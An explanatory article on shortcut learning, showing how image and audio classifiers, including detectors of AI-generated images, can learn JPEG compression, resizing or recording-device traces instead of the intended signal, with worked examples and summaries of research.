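# When classifiers learn the file format or the recording conditions instead of the signal

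## What does it mean for a classifier to learn the encoding?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photograph or generated image, healthy lung or pneumonia, and human or synthetic voice. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and adjust the network until its answers match the labels. The network can learn to rely on any property that separates the categories in those examples, including ones the developers didn't intend. It can learn the file format if the photographs and generated images are saved in different formats, or the microphone if one microphone recorded most of the real voices. The resulting classifier scores well on new data collected in the same way, but its accuracy can collapse on data collected differently. Researchers call this fault shortcut learning, spurious correlation,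 dataset bias, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed able to count but was responding to the faces of its questioners.

### A detector that reads the file format

Suppose a developer wants to detect AI-generated images and gathers 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images. The photographs come mostly from the web, so 950 are JPEG files and 50 are PNG. The generated images come mostly straight from the generator, which saves PNG files, so 950 are PNG and 50 are JPEG. JPEG is a lossy format, which means it discards information to save space. A setting called the quality factor, from 1 to 100, controls how coarsely it rounds the image. PNG is lossless and keeps every pixel value. JPEG's rounding leaves an encoding artefact, a measurable trace of the storage rather than the scene, and a network can detect it from the pixels without access to the file name.

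The rule "JPEG means real" is right on 1,900 of these 2,000 images, or 95%. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the collection as a test, the rule scores about 95% there too. Then a social platform installs the detector, and the platform converts every upload to JPEG. The rule now answers "real" every time. On an even mix of photographs and fakes its accuracy is 50%, and it catches no fakes at all. (If only one upload in a hundred were fake, accuracy would read 99%, and it would still catch none.)

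| Group | Images in the collection | The rule's answer | Images after the platform's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, JPEG | 950 | real (right) | 1,000 |
| Photograph, PNG | 50 | generated (wrong) | 0 |
| Generated, JPEG | 50 | real (wrong) | 1,000 |
| Generated, PNG | 950 | generated (right) | 0 |

The rows follow a notation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which gives each item a class label and a second label for whether the unwanted property is present. Each pair of labels defines a group. The rule scores 95% overall but is wrong on every item in two of the groups. Reweighting methods rely on the 100 exceptions in those two groups.

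In symbols, let *y* be the label and *s* the format. In the collection, P(*y* = real | *s* = JPEG) is 950/1,000, or 0.95. On the platform it is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. Bayes' rule shows where the association went:

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{JPEG})=\frac{P(\text{JPEG}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real})}{P(\text{JPEG}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real})+P(\text{JPEG}\mid\text{generated})\,P(\text{generated})}$$

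Once every image is a JPEG, both conditional probabilities on the right equal 1 and the expression reduces to P(real), the share of real images among the uploads. The format then no longer helps to identify real images. The classifier fails because P(*y* | *s*) differs between training and deployment, but it still uses the training value. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) states the general case using separate joint distributions of inputs and labels for training and deployment. It describes a shortcut solution as one that has a low loss on the training distribution but a far higher loss than the best available solution on the deployment distribution.

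In this example, the file format is a confound, a property that correlates with the label in the collected data but is not what the developer wants to detect. "JPEG means real" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fails when a confound changes. Confounds often come from the source that a set of files shares, such as a website, hospital, device, speaker or generator. Some are encoding artefacts, and others are recording conditions (the device, its settings, the room, the operator and the site). An internal test uses new data from the training sources, and an external test uses data from other sources. The developer's random fifth was an internal test, and a larger one would only have made the 95% estimate more precise.

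Accuracy depends on the mix of classes, so many studies report AUC or the equal error rate (EER) instead. AUC is the probability that a random positive case (here, a generated image) scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. If the format rule gives PNG files a score of 1 and JPEG files a score of 0, a generated image in the developer's test scores higher than a photograph with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Counting half the probability of a tie adds 0.0475, for an AUC of 0.95. On the platform every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5. Research on speech more often uses the EER, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal. The format rule's EER is 5% on the developer's test and 50%, which is chance, on the platform.

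A detector that uses traces of the generator and is right 90% of the time, whatever the format, would score five points lower than the format rule on the developer's test. A developer who chose by score would therefore pick the format rule, even though it is useless as a detector.

### Overfitting, leakage and lack of robustness

Overfitting, the better-known failure, occurs when a network memorises its training examples instead of finding a pattern they share. A random held-out test reveals this, because memorised answers don't help with new images. The format rule, however, passes that test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the decision rules that fit the training data by how well they generalise. Overfitted rules fail a random held-out test, shortcuts pass that test but fail on data that differ systematically, and the remaining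 rules work on both.

In one toy experiment, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it was reduced to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. It could also have solved the original task by learning shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on pictures with the original layout and sizes, so testing on such pictures could not have shown which one the network had learned.

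Leakage, in the narrow sense, means that the same item or person appears in both the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a histopathology study that made a claim about new patients but tested on patients already in its training set. The usual fix is to remove duplicates and use a group-aware split, which keeps all items from one source in the same set. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, calls for such a split when the data come from patients.

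The format example needs no leakage, since the rule would still score 95% if all 2,000 images were unrelated to one another. Leakage makes the test score too high even for new people from the same hospital, whereas the 95% is a good estimate for new images gathered as the developer gathered them. It doesn't apply to the platform's images because they arrive by another route. However, definitions of leakage vary. Kapoor and Narayanan define it broadly, as any spurious relationship that arises from collecting, sampling or pre-processing the data, which includes the format rule. Their tally of 329 affected papers in 17 fields uses this broad definition.

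Lack of robustness is easy to confuse with a confound, because in both cases a detector does worse on compressed images. A detector that lacks robustness fails because compression has destroyed the evidence it needs. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) separates the two by comparing the score, the probability a detector assigns to "generated", before and after compression. If compression only destroys evidence, scores for photographs rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated images fall towards it. If the detector has learned to treat compression as a sign of one class, the scores for both tend to move in the same direction.

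They demonstrated this with three detectors built from the same 800 photographs and 800 generated images. The first was trained with random JPEG compression on both classes. Averaged over the quality levels, compressing its test images raised its scores by only 0.08 for photographs and lowered them by only 0.03 for generated images. The second was trained on photographs at quality 80 and uncompressed generated images, nearly the same setup as the worked example above. Compression lowered its scores by 0.49 for photographs and 0.57 for generated images, so both classes moved towards "real". The third was trained on generated images at quality 80 and uncompressed photographs, and compression raised its scores by 0.62 for photographs and 0.25 for generated images. A standard robustness check, which compresses both classes equally and records accuracy, gave very similar results for the second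 and third detectors, although the second lets fakes through and the third flags genuine photographs.

A single detector can have both problems. The platform's conversion might well weaken the generator's traces, which would make the 90% detector lose some accuracy too. Training on more compressed images of both kinds might recover part of that accuracy.

### A confound for one purpose is the signal for another

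Forensic examiners use models that identify which camera took a picture. These models are supposed to rely on traces left by the sensor and the camera's processing. The scene is a confound here, because if one camera took all the beach pictures in the training set, the model may learn to recognise beaches instead. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use) retain information about the camera. To keep the subject from revealing the camera, the researchers blanked out the central 95% of every image. For many encoders, a simple classifier could still identify the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance among nine manufacturers. In a separate experiment, they varied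 processing traces, such as JPEG quality, while the task was to recognise what the picture showed. The traces improved recognition when they matched the right answer and worsened it when they conflicted with that answer.

The intended rule therefore depends on the task, not on the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses the example of a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds by relying on the water in the background. The background is spurious if the task is to judge the bird, but if the task is to judge its habitat, the background is the relevant evidence and the plumage is irrelevant. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from correlations that sampling introduces. The link between photographs and JPEG in the developer's collection comes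 mostly from sampling, since anyone can save a generated image as a JPEG.

They recommend keeping the word "confounder" for its stricter meaning in causal analysis, a common cause of two things. In the format example, the common cause would be the decision to take photographs from the web and fakes from the generator, which determined both the label and the format. Most machine-learning papers use the word for the format itself.

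Purpose also explains why detectors of generated images are difficult cases. A program that recognises cows can ignore compression, because compression doesn't change whether an image shows a cow. But a generated image may look exactly like a photograph, and Ricker and colleagues argue that a detector therefore has to rely on low-level traces that people cannot see. Compression and resizing leave similar traces, so a developer who removes all low-level detail to eliminate the confound may also remove the signal.

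### From the tank story to naming the dataset

The most famous example of the fault probably never happened. In the usual telling, researchers train a network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks. It classifies held-out photographs perfectly but fails on the Pentagon's own pictures, because the photographer had shot the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. The writer Gwern collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. None leads back to a primary source. Jeff Kaufman, who also looked for one, reports in *Detecting Tanks* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in an influential paper without citing a source.

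The tank story probably began with a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a tank-detecting network and suggested that it only told bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his guess. Gwern also points out that people who retell the story confuse different faults. In some versions the network already fails on held-out pictures from the same batch, which would be overfitting.

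A documented case comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of images for an object-recognition contest. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps to show which pixels contributed most to a classifier's decision. For a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, the heatmap on certain horse pictures highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The organisers had crawled the pictures from the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

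Strictly speaking, the tag is a visible part of the picture rather than a trace of its encoding. The same study found something closer to an encoding artefact in a neural network trained on the same data. This network used the horse and rider instead of the tag, but for aeroplanes it relied partly on the padding that the researchers' software added at the borders to make each image square. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

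Dataset-naming experiments test whether a classifier can tell which collection a picture came from. If it can, each collection has a signature, which becomes a possible shortcut whenever the collections differ in their labels. When each collection contains only one label (complete confounding), identifying the collection is enough to predict the label. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets. It named the right dataset 39% of the time, where chance is 8%. When they used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, it reached 61%, where chance is 20%. Much of the signature came from content, since one collection had more side views of cars and another had more racing cars. Even so, average precision at finding pictures with cars fell from 53.4% when training and testing used the same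 dataset to 27.5% when testing used other datasets.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network was right 84.7% of the time on new images, where chance was 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task. As a control, Liu and He drew three artificial "datasets" at random from a single collection. Networks could memorise small versions of these perfectly but scored about 33% on new images, as expected from overfitting when the datasets have no signature to find. With the real collections, randomly cropping, recolouring and blending the training images raised accuracy from 76.8% to 84.7%. This routine augmentation did not remove whatever the networks were using, although Gwern had argued that it makes a tank-style failure unlikely today. It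 may well remove a cue as crude as overall brightness.

Researchers disagree about what the networks were using. Liu and He suspected traces of JPEG compression and tested for them by corrupting both training and test images. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 75.1% under strong noise, so they concluded that low-level signatures were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that these corruptions miss the most durable trace, which comes from resizing. The collections differ in typical image size, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves marks that depend on its original size. When they gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Networks trained only on the difference between each image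 and a resized copy of it reached 88 to 89% accuracy, higher than on the images themselves.

The textures are strong evidence, since they have no subject matter to recognise. The difference images are weaker evidence, because the fine detail that resizing removes includes the outlines of objects, so some content probably remains. Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three clusters by content, without using the dataset names, and the clusters matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They take this to mean that the collections barely differ in what they depict. But a simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, so those features carry information about the dataset that clustering missed. It is still unclear whether that information is subject matter or traces of resizing. Resizing traces are enough to identify an image's dataset much of the time, but nobody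 has yet measured how much of the 84.7% they account for.

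## How do formats and devices leave traces a network can read?

An image file can carry traces of its history in its header, its dimensions and its decoded values. The header, a block of information at the start of the file, holds the format's signature, the compression settings and often the make of the camera. The dimensions can reveal the source if, for example, one website shrinks every picture to 640 pixels across and another doesn't. The decoded values are the numbers that software produces for each pixel when it opens the file. Audio files likewise have a header, a length and a series of decoded samples.

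Most classifiers receive only the decoded values. The loading software discards the header and usually resizes or crops every picture to one shape, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so the original dimensions are lost. Deleting metadata or renaming files therefore doesn't remove the traces in the decoded values. File names can also be wrong about the format. In *DALL·E Images in ChatGPT Environment Saved as WEBP Despite PNG Extension*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that images from the ChatGPT phone app had names ending in ".png" but were WEBP files, a different format that is often lossy. Sorting a collection by file extension would put such images in the wrong group.

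### JPEG, step by step

JPEG saves space because people notice brightness more than colour, and coarse patterns more than fine ones. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, and the colour values measure how far blue and red differ from it. Many encoders then keep only one pair of colour values for each 2 × 2 square of pixels, a step called chroma subsampling. The decoder fills in the missing colour values from those that remain, which makes the fine detail in the red, green and blue channels more correlated.

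Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, isolated this effect. They took 200 uncompressed photographs, applied only the colour conversion and the subsampling, reversed both, and measured the correlation between the channels' fine detail. It ranged from 0.1 to about 0.45 in the untouched photographs, and the two steps raised it by at least 0.2. They mainly studied JPEG AI, a newer format based on neural networks, but ordinary JPEG prepares colours in a similar way and, at quality 50, raised the correlation almost as much. At qualities 20 and 5 the correlation weakened again, possibly because very coarse rounding disturbs each channel differently.

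Next, the encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 values and processes each block separately. Because it rounds each block on its own, small jumps appear where blocks meet, and these form a faint grid with lines every eight pixels.

Within each block, the encoder applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values as a sum of 64 wave patterns. These range from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. The coefficient *F*(*u*, *v*) gives the amount of each pattern:

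$$F(u,v)=\tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *f*(*x*, *y*) is the value at position (*x*, *y*) minus 128, *C*(0) is 1/√2, and *C* is 1 otherwise. The reverse transform restores the block, apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

The encoder then discards information by dividing each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounding the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, the file stores 4, and the decoder returns 40. Every coefficient between 35 and 45 also comes back as 40. In an uncompressed photograph, this coefficient can take any value from block to block. After JPEG, the values cluster at multiples of 10 with gaps between them, so a histogram of them looks like a comb.

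Fine patterns usually get larger steps than coarse ones, and the quality factor scales the whole table of steps. The widely used libjpeg software treats one mid-frequency brightness coefficient as follows:

| Quality factor | Step | 37 stored as | Decoded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| 10 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The spacing of the comb therefore reveals the quality setting as well as the format. (Compressing an image twice with different settings leaves a more complicated comb.)

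The encoder packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss. To display the picture, the decoder reverses the process and rounds each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. This rounding blurs the comb slightly. In a grey picture, it gives each pixel an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the cosine transform leaves that unchanged. A coefficient recomputed from the decoded pixels typically lands within a few tenths of 40, a small error when the clusters are 10 apart. At quality 100, where every step is 1, the comb is much fainter.

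Two collections saved at the same JPEG quality can still differ, because programs implement JPEG differently. Bergmann and colleagues list earlier studies that found distinct marks left by the way a program rounds, converts coefficients to whole numbers or subsamples colour.

Saving a decoded JPEG as a PNG keeps the traces of JPEG compression. PNG is lossless, so it preserves the values JPEG has already rounded, and a 37 that was rounded to 40 stays 40. The file is larger and has a new name, but a network receives exactly the same numbers as before.

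Test sets can contain JPEG traces that their builders missed. When Ricker and colleagues measured how compression shifts the scores of six detectors, they used the Synthbuster collection of generated images but left out the pictures from Adobe's Firefly generator, because these were JPEGs despite being saved as PNGs. Their footnote doesn't make clear whether someone had converted JPEGs to PNG or given JPEG files the wrong extension. Either way, the decoded pixel values carry JPEG's rounding, so including these pictures would have put compressed images in a baseline meant to be uncompressed.

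Hidden compression might also explain a result in the colour experiment. Bergmann and colleagues found that images from Firefly and Midjourney had channel correlations comparable to those of ordinary JPEGs, while images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL had much lower ones. They tentatively link this difference to Firefly's and Midjourney's more natural colours. If their Firefly images had already been JPEG-compressed, as Synthbuster's had, that compression would be a simpler explanation for Firefly's result.

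### Resizing, audio codecs and devices

Resizing software calculates new pixels from old ones, and the formula leaves a pattern. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, 20, 60 and 30, and the software inserts a new pixel midway between the 20 and the 60. Linear interpolation averages the two neighbours and gives 40. A common version of bicubic interpolation uses four neighbours with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, which gives 42.5. Many pixels in an enlarged picture are therefore predictable from their neighbours, in a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Shrinking a picture averages out noise and removes the finest detail. If the software skips the averaging, that detail turns into false, coarser patterns.

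MP3 and AAC compress sound roughly the way JPEG compresses images. The encoder cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about a fortieth of a second and splits each frame into frequency bands. It estimates which sounds a listener won't hear because louder ones mask them, and rounds the values in those bands coarsely. In some bands everything rounds to zero, which leaves holes in the spectrum. At low bit rates, the encoder usually also drops everything above a cut-off frequency, often around 16 kHz for MP3 at 128 kilobits per second. Converting the result to a lossless format such as WAV or FLAC doesn't restore what was lost.

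The original sampling rate leaves a similar cutoff in the spectrum. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold only frequencies up to 8 kHz. If a developer converts it to 44,100 samples per second to match other files, the band above 8 kHz stays almost empty, and a network can detect the conversion from the loudness of that band alone.

Lossy audio compression can disrupt a good classifier even when listeners would hardly mind the change. Rao and Peters (2021), in *On the Effect of Coding Artifacts on Acoustic Scene Classification*, tested a leading system that sorts ten-second recordings into ten settings, such as park, tram and airport. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the original files, 74.1% after AAC at 64 kilobits per second, 72.4% after MP3 at the same rate, and 35.2% after MP3 at 32 kilobits per second. An automatic estimate of perceived sound quality was a poor predictor of the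 drop in accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was about 61% with one codec and 35% with another, although their quality estimates were nearly equal.

Because every class received the same compression, this experiment shows a lack of robustness rather than a shortcut. It does show that codec traces survive conversion to the log-mel spectrum, a coarse summary of loudness by frequency that many audio networks take as input. Rao and Peters also added compressed copies of the training clips and retrained one part of the system. Accuracy on MP3 at 32 kilobits per second, a setting absent from that training, rose from 30.1% to 59.8%, while accuracy on the original recordings barely changed (72.1% before, 72.0% after). Accuracy on SBC, a Bluetooth codec also absent from training, rose by only about three points.

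Recording devices leave traces before any encoder runs. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light, so a pixel's value is roughly *L*(1 + *k*) plus random noise, where *L* is the light reaching it and *k* is a small constant particular to that pixel. The pattern of *k* values stays much the same from photograph to photograph. A recorded voice passes through two filters:

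$$\text{recording}=m*(r*\text{voice}+\text{background})+\text{electronic noise}$$

The asterisk means convolution, *r* is the room's echo and *m* is the microphone's response, which boosts some frequencies and weakens others. Both affect the whole recording, regardless of who is speaking or what they say. Medical scanners differ in sharpness, noise and contrast. Pathology laboratories also dye tissue before scanning it, and differences in the dye or the timing shift the colour of a whole slide.

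### Why training favours these cues

Compression and device traces are present in every item, can often be detected from a small region, and take little computation to detect. A 224 × 224 image contains 784 JPEG blocks. Suppose a simple filter could look at one block and tell JPEG from PNG correctly only 55% of the time. If the blocks' errors were independent, a majority vote over all 784 would be right more than 99% of the time. Real blocks share a scene, so their errors are not independent and the gain is smaller. A convolutional network is still well suited to this kind of vote because it applies the same small filters everywhere and averages the results. A dog's ear, by contrast, appears in one place, varies in size and angle, and is missing from some pictures.

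The training method adds to the advantage. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce the average error. A cue present in every example pushes the same weights in the same direction at every step, so the network learns it early. With the usual loss function for classification, the push from each example is proportional to the gap between the network's probability and the right answer. An untrained network that gives both answers equal probability has a gap of 0.5. Once the network has learned the format rule from the previous section and gives the rule's answer 95% probability, the gap falls to 0.05 on the 1,900 images that fit the rule, and each of them exerts only a tenth of its original push towards learning anything else. Each of the 100 exceptions still exerts a strong push, but there are few of them.

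Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiments on it, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

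In one experiment, networks trained on data in which one simple feature and many banded features each predicted the label perfectly relied on the simple feature alone. Shuffling that feature between test examples reduced their accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the banded features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was removed from the training data, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

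In a version with images, each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

In the experiment most relevant to file formats, a simple feature was right 95% of the time and banded features were right 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. The banded features would have given a higher score on an ordinary test, but the networks didn't learn to use them, even after a search over learning rates and other settings.

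Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how often a feature gives the right label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (availability), which such experiments tend to mix. They built data from two hidden features, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. They then compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which should also make some use of the shortcut. Given enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive, and this tendency was stronger in deeper networks.

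The same thing happened in pictures where the features were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was less predictive. On photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. They classified birds on mismatched backgrounds better when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. JPEG's traces should be highly available because they cover the entire image. But their signal is very weak, and in these experiments a stronger signal made a feature more available. None of the experiments used a compression trace, so we can only infer how available one is relative to a feature such as an animal's shape.

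### Where the theory is unsettled

Theorists disagree on what "simple" means. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists several definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary, low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs, and whether a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, but they may disagree about compression. A JPEG comb is a high-frequency part of the image because it is fine detail, yet the rule that maps it to a label may be very simple. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn from either a few low-frequency components of an image or many high-frequency ones. A trace that covers the whole picture could consist of many high-frequency components.

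Evidence for an extreme bias also comes largely from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which is easier to supply when the researcher has built the dataset. Even the digit-and-photograph result is disputed. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest components of the trained networks respond to the photograph. A network may therefore contain information about the photograph even if its final answer depends only on the digit.

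A third disagreement concerns which networks have the bias. Hermann and colleagues proved, for idealised two-layer networks, that purely linear ones show no preference for the more available feature, while networks with the common ReLU activation do. The proof assumes very wide networks and very little scatter within each class. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the second assumption. In their analysis, linear networks favour shortcuts too when most examples follow the shortcut. For groups of examples whose average signals have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the trained network's weight on a group's direction is

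$$w=\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the scatter within groups. Take one group with 45% of the data and another with 5%. With a scatter of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six to one. With a scatter of 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance almost disappears.

The two results are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues varied the strength of a feature's signal, while Lim and colleagues varied how many examples carry it, which is closer to the case of a collection in which 95% of photographs are JPEGs. Lim and colleagues also found that penalising very confident outputs, a known remedy, can leave the shortcut's influence in place. This counts against the view that pressure towards confident answers is the main cause. They acknowledge that their theory rests on simple data and linear networks, but their measurements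 on ResNet-18 were consistent with it.

Whether more data helps is a practical question, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate the answer. They model a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

$$\text{total cost}=\text{bits to describe the rule}+N\times\text{bits per label, given the rule}$$

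With few examples (small *N*), the first term dominates and favors a simple shortcut. As *N* grows, accuracy matters more. Suppose the format rule is right 75% of the time and needs 0.81 bits per label, while a rule based on the generator's traces is right 90% of the time and needs 0.47. If the generator rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description once the collection exceeds about 2,900 images. But if the format rule is right 95% of the time, it needs only 0.29 bits per label. It is then both simpler and more accurate, so collecting more data in the same way would never favor the generator rule. At most, the network would learn to use both cues.

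According to this theory, more data can even do harm, because a large enough collection makes it worthwhile for a network to learn complicated signatures of each source that it would not learn from a smaller one. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and source-specific watermarks, and report that networks changed features in the order the theory predicts.

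The type of network may also matter. Paren trained transformers (the architecture behind language models) and simpler multilayer perceptrons on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The transformers coped better with noisy cues but struggled to learn complex ones, even when these were highly predictive. The perceptrons showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

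### Processing traces in 47 image encoders

The experiments so far trained networks on data with a built-in shortcut. Ramos and colleagues asked whether existing general-purpose encoders already contain processing traces. Developers often build a classifier by freezing such an encoder's weights and training a small model on its output. Any trace in that output is available to the small model as a shortcut from the start.

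The researchers tested 47 encoders. Twenty-four were contrastive vision-language models, such as CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. Eleven were trained on labelled images, and twelve were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on images without labels or captions. The researchers processed ordinary pictures in different ways and trained a linear classifier, the simplest kind, to identify the processing from each encoder's output. They used six JPEG settings (qualities 75, 85 and 95, each with and without chroma subsampling), three levels of sharpening, three sizes and four interpolation methods.

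The best vision-language models made it possible to identify an image's JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy, where chance is 17%, 33% and 33% respectively. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still did well above chance, which is 25%. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing. People rarely notice these mild settings, and the images already had an unknown processing history.

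The manufacturer test from the previous section, which masked the centre of each image, used 356,459 photographs from Flickr. The researchers put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, and checked that the encoders could not recognise objects in the masked images. All the vision-language models exceeded 20% accuracy (chance was 11%). Some of them, but no self-supervised models, exceeded 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, so the models probably identify the manufacturer partly from the subject when they see the whole picture.

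A trace in the output does no harm unless it affects the answer. To test this, the researchers classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar encoder output, and varied how processing lined up with the subject. If the test image is a dog saved at quality 75, the five arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Training images of dogs | Training images of other things | Typical effect on accuracy |
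|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | quality 75 | quality 75 | baseline |
| All different | quality 95 | quality 95 | slightly lower |
| Uniform | random setting | random setting | slightly lower |
| Same class matches | quality 75 | quality 95 | higher in sensitive encoders |
| Other classes match | quality 95 | quality 75 | lower in sensitive encoders |

JPEG had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference. Vision-language models were again the most affected. The "all different" row shows the usual robustness test, where the encoders look almost unharmed. The damage appears only when processing and subject vary together. The last two rows show deliberately extreme cases, since they require a new training set for every test image, but a collection with complete confounding comes close to these conditions.

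The camera test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other scenes. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One model's share of correct first choices fell from nearly 100% to below 85%, because it more often chose a different scene taken with the same type of camera over the near-identical partner.

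Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders retain fewer traces than vision-language models because of augmentation. Self-supervised encoders train on heavily altered copies of each image, while vision-language models mostly do not. To test the idea, they trained a CLIP-type model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, both from scratch and starting from an existing model. With these alterations, a linear classifier was much worse at identifying how an image had been processed, and processing interfered much less with recognition. The reduction in camera traces was smaller and less consistent.

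This differs from Liu and He's dataset-naming game, where augmentation raised accuracy. There, the label was the image's source, so training favored any trace of the source that survived the alterations. A caption rarely depends on the JPEG setting, so a model that learns from captions loses little by discarding information about it. Augmentation doesn't explain everything, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, retains less information about JPEG than related models even though it was trained without heavy augmentation. The remaining causes are hard to trace because many of these models were trained on private data with undisclosed methods.

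Several recent detectors of generated images use a frozen CLIP-type encoder. Ramos and colleagues presume that these encoders can detect generated images for the same reason they detect compression and camera type.

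## Do detectors of AI-generated images recognise the generator or the JPEG?

As in the earlier example, real-world datasets for training detectors of generated images often store web photographs as JPEG and generated images as PNG. The two classes usually differ in size too, because web photographs come in many sizes while most generators produce images of one fixed size. Format and size then both correlate with the label, and format is completely confounded with it if every photograph is a JPEG and every generated image is a PNG.

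GenImage, one of the largest collections for training and testing such detectors, follows this pattern. Its real photographs are JPEGs from ImageNet, a collection of web pictures sorted by subject. Most have a quality factor of 96, and they typically measure around 450 × 450 pixels. Its fakes are PNGs from eight generators. Midjourney's are 1024 pixels square; those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and Wukong are 512; those from GLIDE, ADM and VQDM are 256; and BigGAN's are 128.

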